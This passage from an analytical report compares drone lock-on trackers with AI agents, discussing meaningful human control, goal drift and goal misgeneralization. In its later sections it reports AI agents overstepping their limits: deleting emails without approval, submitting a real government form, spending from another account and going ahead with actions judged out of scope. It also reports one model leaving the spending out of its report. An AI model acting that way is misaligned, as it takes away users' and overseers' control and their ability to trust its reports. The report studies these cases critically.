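When operators try to obey the law, the effect of lock-on depends on how the army uses the extra accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that pilots mark the wrong object in one attack out of ten. Suppose also that drones succeed 43 percent of the time when steered by hand and 75 percent with lock-on, and that the tracker never leaves the marked object.

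| | Hits on the right object | Hits on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| 100 drones flown by hand | 39 | 4 |
| 100 drones with lock-on | 68 | 8 |
| 57 drones with lock-on | 39 | 4 |

The share of hits that strike the wrong object is the same in every row, because lock-on guides a drone equally well to a rightly or wrongly chosen target. If an army launches as many drones as before, it will hit more tanks and also more cars that pilots mistook for military ones. If it only wants to destroy as many vehicles as before, it can do so with 57 drones, and its wrong strikes will not rise. Fewer drones would also crash in places nobody chose. Neither side is short of targets or drones, so both seem more likely to use the modules to attack more.

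The example favours lock-on because it assumes that trackers never leave the marked object, though they sometimes do, and that pilots flying by hand never notice their own mistakes. If pilots recognised half of the wrong targets during the approach and pulled away, 100 hand-flown drones would hit only two wrong objects. To make up the difference, lock-on would need to help pilots choose better, perhaps by letting them study the target while the software flies. Nobody has measured how often pilots catch their mistakes this way or whether lock-on improves their choices.

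### The records that would allow a comparison

A real comparison would need records of individual attacks, and many of these probably exist already.

| Record | What it would show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's video at lock-on, with the mark visible | Which object the pilot designated | The drone unit, if its control station saves the video |
| Video from a second drone, or photographs of the wreck | Which object the drone struck | The drone unit and the defence ministry |
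| The control station's signal log | Whether the pilot could still see and steer | The drone unit |
| A list of every launch, including failures and aborted attacks | How many attempts each hit took | The drone unit and the General Staff |
| Verified casualties by place and time | Whether the strike harmed civilians | UN monitors and Ukrainian prosecutors |

The best record of what the tracker was following is on the drone and is usually lost on impact, so investigators would depend mostly on footage from the pilot's screen and from other drones.

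Ukraine is well placed to collect such footage. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine's military application Vezha streams drone video and lets staff analyse it together. CSIS reports that the defence ministry also holds a large battlefield dataset and can let companies train their models on selected parts of it in a protected environment. The ministry could use the same arrangement to let outside researchers test how often trackers stay on the marked object. Ukraine has opened sensitive data to outsiders before, when RUSI had access to the General Staff's records in 2024.

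Russia is much less likely to do so. It left 35 written requests from the UN commission unanswered, and it is not known to have published figures for its own lock-on drones.

The UN monitors recommended that armies systematically review their short-range drone operations afterwards for compliance with the law and revise their tactical guidance accordingly. These reviews would produce most of the records in the table if units also reported the attacks that went wrong.

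The fairest test would be to give the modules to randomly chosen crews within the same units and compare them with crews who fly by hand against similar targets in the same weeks. Reviewers who did not know which drones had the module would then record whether each drone hit the marked object, another object or nothing, and judge separately whether the marked object was a lawful target. About 2,300 launches with the module and 2,300 without it would usually be enough to tell a 1 percent rate of strikes on the wrong object from a 2 percent rate. According to press accounts, Ukrainian factories fit The Fourth Law's modules to many times that number of drones every month.

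## What lock-on shows about handing a human goal to a machine

A pilot who locks a drone onto a truck and then loses the video has given a machine a goal and left it to finish alone. People now do something similar with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, writing code or sorting email. Lock-on is a simpler case, and each of its main parts has a rough counterpart in an agent.

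| Lock-on | A task given to an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Designation: the pilot marks a truck | The user gives an instruction |
| Reference picture: the tracker's copy of what the pilot marked | The agent's stored version of the instruction |
| Track drift or track swap: the tracker follows the road or another truck | The agent pursues something that has come to stand in for the goal |
| Re-acquisition: the tracker finds a match after losing the truck | The agent works out afresh what the instruction means, without asking |

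### Two conditions for human control

By 2018 many states and campaigners agreed that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions that any autonomous system must meet, including weapons and self-driving cars.

One condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts around it. The two philosophers call this "tracking", after Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, but this report calls it responsiveness to avoid confusion with following an image. Nozick held that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. For a weapon, the equivalent question is what it would have done if children had been standing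 beside the target.

A drone that hits the right truck on an empty road can therefore still fail the test, because it would have hit the truck even if a family had walked up to it. The drone responds to some facts, such as the truck turning left, but once the link is gone it does not respond to a white flag.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to the whole system, including the people in it. While the link works, the pilot can see the family and steer away, so the pilot and drone together can respond to reasons that the drone alone cannot.

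Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can keep control without being present at every moment, from a distance and through decisions made earlier. They add that designers can sometimes meet the condition by simplifying the surroundings, as when a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists has a lane to itself. The equivalent for lock-on is to use it only where civilians are very unlikely to appear within the next 18 seconds. A drone over an open field near the front comes much closer to meeting the condition than the same drone in a village.

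The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. By the same reasoning, a pilot who locks on knowing that the link will fail is responsible for what the drone does afterwards.

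People who consider the decision complete at lock-on can meet this condition more easily than the responsiveness condition, since somebody marked the truck. But this condition also requires understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will take responsibility for using it, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so nobody meets the condition.

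Lock-on could easily produce the same gap. An engineer may know that a tracker confuses similar trucks and expect the pilot to allow for it. The pilot may accept responsibility for the strike after less than a day of training, without having seen a figure for how often the tracker leaves its target. A Javelin gunner with 80 hours of instruction is better prepared, but even the Javelin's display doesn't show how good the lock is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers have a duty to let users check whether a system will allow them to do what they ought to do.

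Their conditions are a minimum, and an attack that meets them can still be wrong. They say a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the blame is easy to trace. On that reasoning, a drone that an operator deliberately locks onto a civilian's car is under meaningful human control, and the crime is the operator's choice of target.

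### When the stored instruction fades

A tracker that keeps updating its reference picture gradually loses the one image a person checked. AI agents can lose their instructions in a similar way. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so on long tasks the software running it condenses earlier text to make room. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, this can silently erase safety rules given at the start of the task. The software keeps what is useful for the task, and a rule may not come up again until the agent breaks it.

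SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the software apparently lost her rule when it condensed the text it was working from. The agent began deleting emails, and she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The account is second-hand, and the explanation for the lost rule is likely but unproven.

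Yue's agent seems to have lost the instruction itself, but an agent can also keep the instruction and attach it to the wrong thing. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls the first failure "commitment drift", in which the goal is missing from the text the model is working with. It calls the second "binding drift", in which the goal is still in the text but the model has lost the connection between the goal and the object it concerns.

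A track swap resembles binding drift, because the software is still following "the target" but now treats a different truck as the target. Repeating the instruction helps an agent that has lost it, but would not help an agent with binding drift, which still has the instruction but is applying it to the wrong file.

Both kinds of failure are hard to catch while they are happening. Goal drift in agents "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions", according to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), and a tracker can similarly slide off a truck a tenth of a pixel at a time. A check at the end of the task may find an agent's error only after it has done much work, and a drone's task ends at impact, when it is too late to correct the error.

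Newer language models resist goal drift better, but they may not notice it in work they take over. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which models traded shares for a fictional hedge fund, with instructions to maximise its profits. Recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction. A tracker that starts with a corrupted reference picture has the same problem, because the picture is its only evidence of what the pilot wanted.

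### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can also have the wrong goal from the start without anyone noticing. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In new conditions, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. In one experiment, the software played a simple video game called CoinRun. It started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end.

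The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had been rewarded correctly in training, but going right and getting the coin had earned exactly the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Someone who looked only at the agent's score could have mistaken this for partial success. In a later repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at staying alive.

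Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This works when the designers know which two goals the agent might confuse. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that two goals can produce identical behaviour in training and differ only in conditions the agent has not met. The solid marks on a Javelin gunner's display are similarly ambiguous, because they cannot show whether the lock will hold in flight.

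The problem persists in more recent experiments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a training method that concentrates on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. Agents that did badly at the intended goal in these experiments were usually still good at a substitute goal that nobody had rewarded. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned to seek one object, or two objects in sequence, and then had to choose between two objects. It aims to predict their choice from their training history, which researchers cannot yet do reliably.

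Goal misgeneralization is a better match for errors in the software that proposes targets than for track drift. A tracker starts with the right truck and may lose it later, whereas the coin agent never had the coin as its goal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A detector trained on pictures of military trucks could similarly learn to look for mud or a tree line, and the fault would not show until the drone flew over a muddy farm.

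A system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that stops working. For example, a drone that homes accurately on the wrong truck can be worse than one that crashes when its link fails. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case, in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost points at every step. An agent that did nothing would have scored about zero.

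### Reading the instruction again without asking

If a commander says "follow those cars" and the cars split up, the instruction becomes ambiguous, and someone or something has to interpret it. *UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives that job to a language model. The system, which exists only in simulation, controls groups of unarmed drones for police pursuits and search and rescue. A person gives commands in ordinary language, the language model checks at intervals whether the drones are still doing what the person asked, and simple control software keeps each drone in position between checks.

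In one simulation, an officer told 24 drones to follow a group of three suspects' cars, and the drones followed them in a grid. The cars separated at a junction. Once they were far enough apart, a rule based on distance divided the drones among the nearest cars, which left three uneven groups in untidy formations. At its next check, the language model applied the officer's original command to the cars' new positions, evened out the groups and put each one into a grid over its own car, without a new order from the officer.

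Following all three cars was a sensible reading of the command, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a success because it spared the officer work. But the officer might have preferred to send every drone after the driver, and the command as quoted did not ask for equal groups either. When the model checks the formation, it is instructed to compare the drones' positions with the command and decide whether to revise, but it is not given the option of asking the officer.

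Zhang and colleagues also prove how closely the drones will keep to their assigned formation. For the error to stay within a tolerance δ, the following must hold:

ε + (w/λ) × (1 − e^(−λΔ)) ≤ δ

Here ε is the error in the language model's reading of the command, measured in metres, and w is a limit on disturbances such as wind and the cars' own movement. λ is the rate at which the control software corrects errors, and Δ is the time between checks. With invented values of 2 metres a second for w, 1 per second for λ and 5 seconds for Δ, the second term is about 2 metres. If the user will accept an error of 5 metres, the model's reading can be off by at most 3 metres.

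The proof shows that the drones will follow the model's output, but it assumes a limit on ε rather than proving one. If the model put the drones over the wrong car, ε would be roughly the distance between that car and the right one, and the control software would hold the grid in the wrong place.

The closest published parallel to a tracker picking up the wrong truck comes from a test by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the company's account, relayed in Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control*, an unreleased model was given the task of filling in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to open, or closed by accident, the model submitted the real form on the real website. The real form presumably looked much like the practice one, and it matched the instruction in every respect except that it was not the practice version.

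### Going beyond what the user allowed

In September 2026 OpenAI gave up its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* confirms. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that one reason was that the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said balancing the two was hard.

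Tracker designers face a similar tradeoff when they decide how poor a match the software should accept before it reports the target as lost.

A model can go beyond its instructions without misreading them. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a case from June 2026 in which an OpenAI research model needed test currency for a task and could not get it in the usual way. It spent some from an account that was not its own, after reasoning that the money was abandoned and worthless. OpenAI concluded in its report on the case that a model might act on its own estimate of the harm when it lacks the account holder's permission. The currency had no real value, so the harm was slight, but the model still did not have permission to spend it.

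The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw similar reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, the model GPT-6.1 was meant to succeed. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes concluded that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway. The tests ran in a simulation without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

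No one knows how common such behaviour is outside tests. SmarterArticles reports on an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of test runs. Developers may deliberately choose test tasks that are likely to make an agent overstep, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

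These cases are also relevant to tracing. The model that spent the test currency left the source of the money out of its final report, and OpenAI found the incident only on 25 September, about three months later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two further incidents "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to let a person both accept responsibility for an action and prevent it, but someone who learns of the action three months later can only accept responsibility.

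### Where the comparison fails

A tracker has one narrow task, so the worst it can do is strike the wrong thing within reach of one drone. When it loses its target, it cannot look for another tool or leave the loss out of a report. An AI agent that fails to get what it needs can try another website or somebody else's account.

The difference in duration is partly misleading, because a tracker and an agent may take similar numbers of steps. A tracker working at 30 frames a second updates its target 540 times during an 18-second flight, and an agent may take only hundreds or thousands of steps over a whole task. But each of the tracker's steps changes only where the drone is heading, while an agent's step can expand what the agent is able to do next, for example by opening an account or sending a message.

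A tracker also makes no plans, and its mistakes are mostly failures to recognise something. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization could in principle cover a simple machine, because it does not require inner desire. It does require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new conditions. The coin agent was able to reach the coin but ran past it. A tracker that loses a truck behind a barn often cannot tell it from the next truck to appear, which Shah and colleagues would call a failure of capability. Better cameras and software would reduce that kind of error, but they would not have made the coin agent pursue the coin.

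Agents have the advantage in another respect. Mint also reports that an unreleased Anthropic model stopped an attack during a test when it recognised that the target organisation was real, not simulated. Anthropic called this encouraging but said it needed more tests to be sure. No tracker could do the same, because its images don't show what a target is or why somebody wants it hit. An agent that reliably stopped for good reasons would meet the responsiveness condition better than any locked drone.

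An agent's user can also usually still be reached. A drone flies on alone because a hill or a jammer has cut the link, so nobody can answer a question. Yue's agent could have waited for her approval, and the model with the practice form could presumably have reported that the form would not open. When an agent reinterprets its instructions without asking, the cause is usually its training or design, not a broken connection. Its makers can therefore require it to stop and ask, which takes little beyond the user's time, while a drone's maker has to decide before the flight whether losing the link should end the attack.
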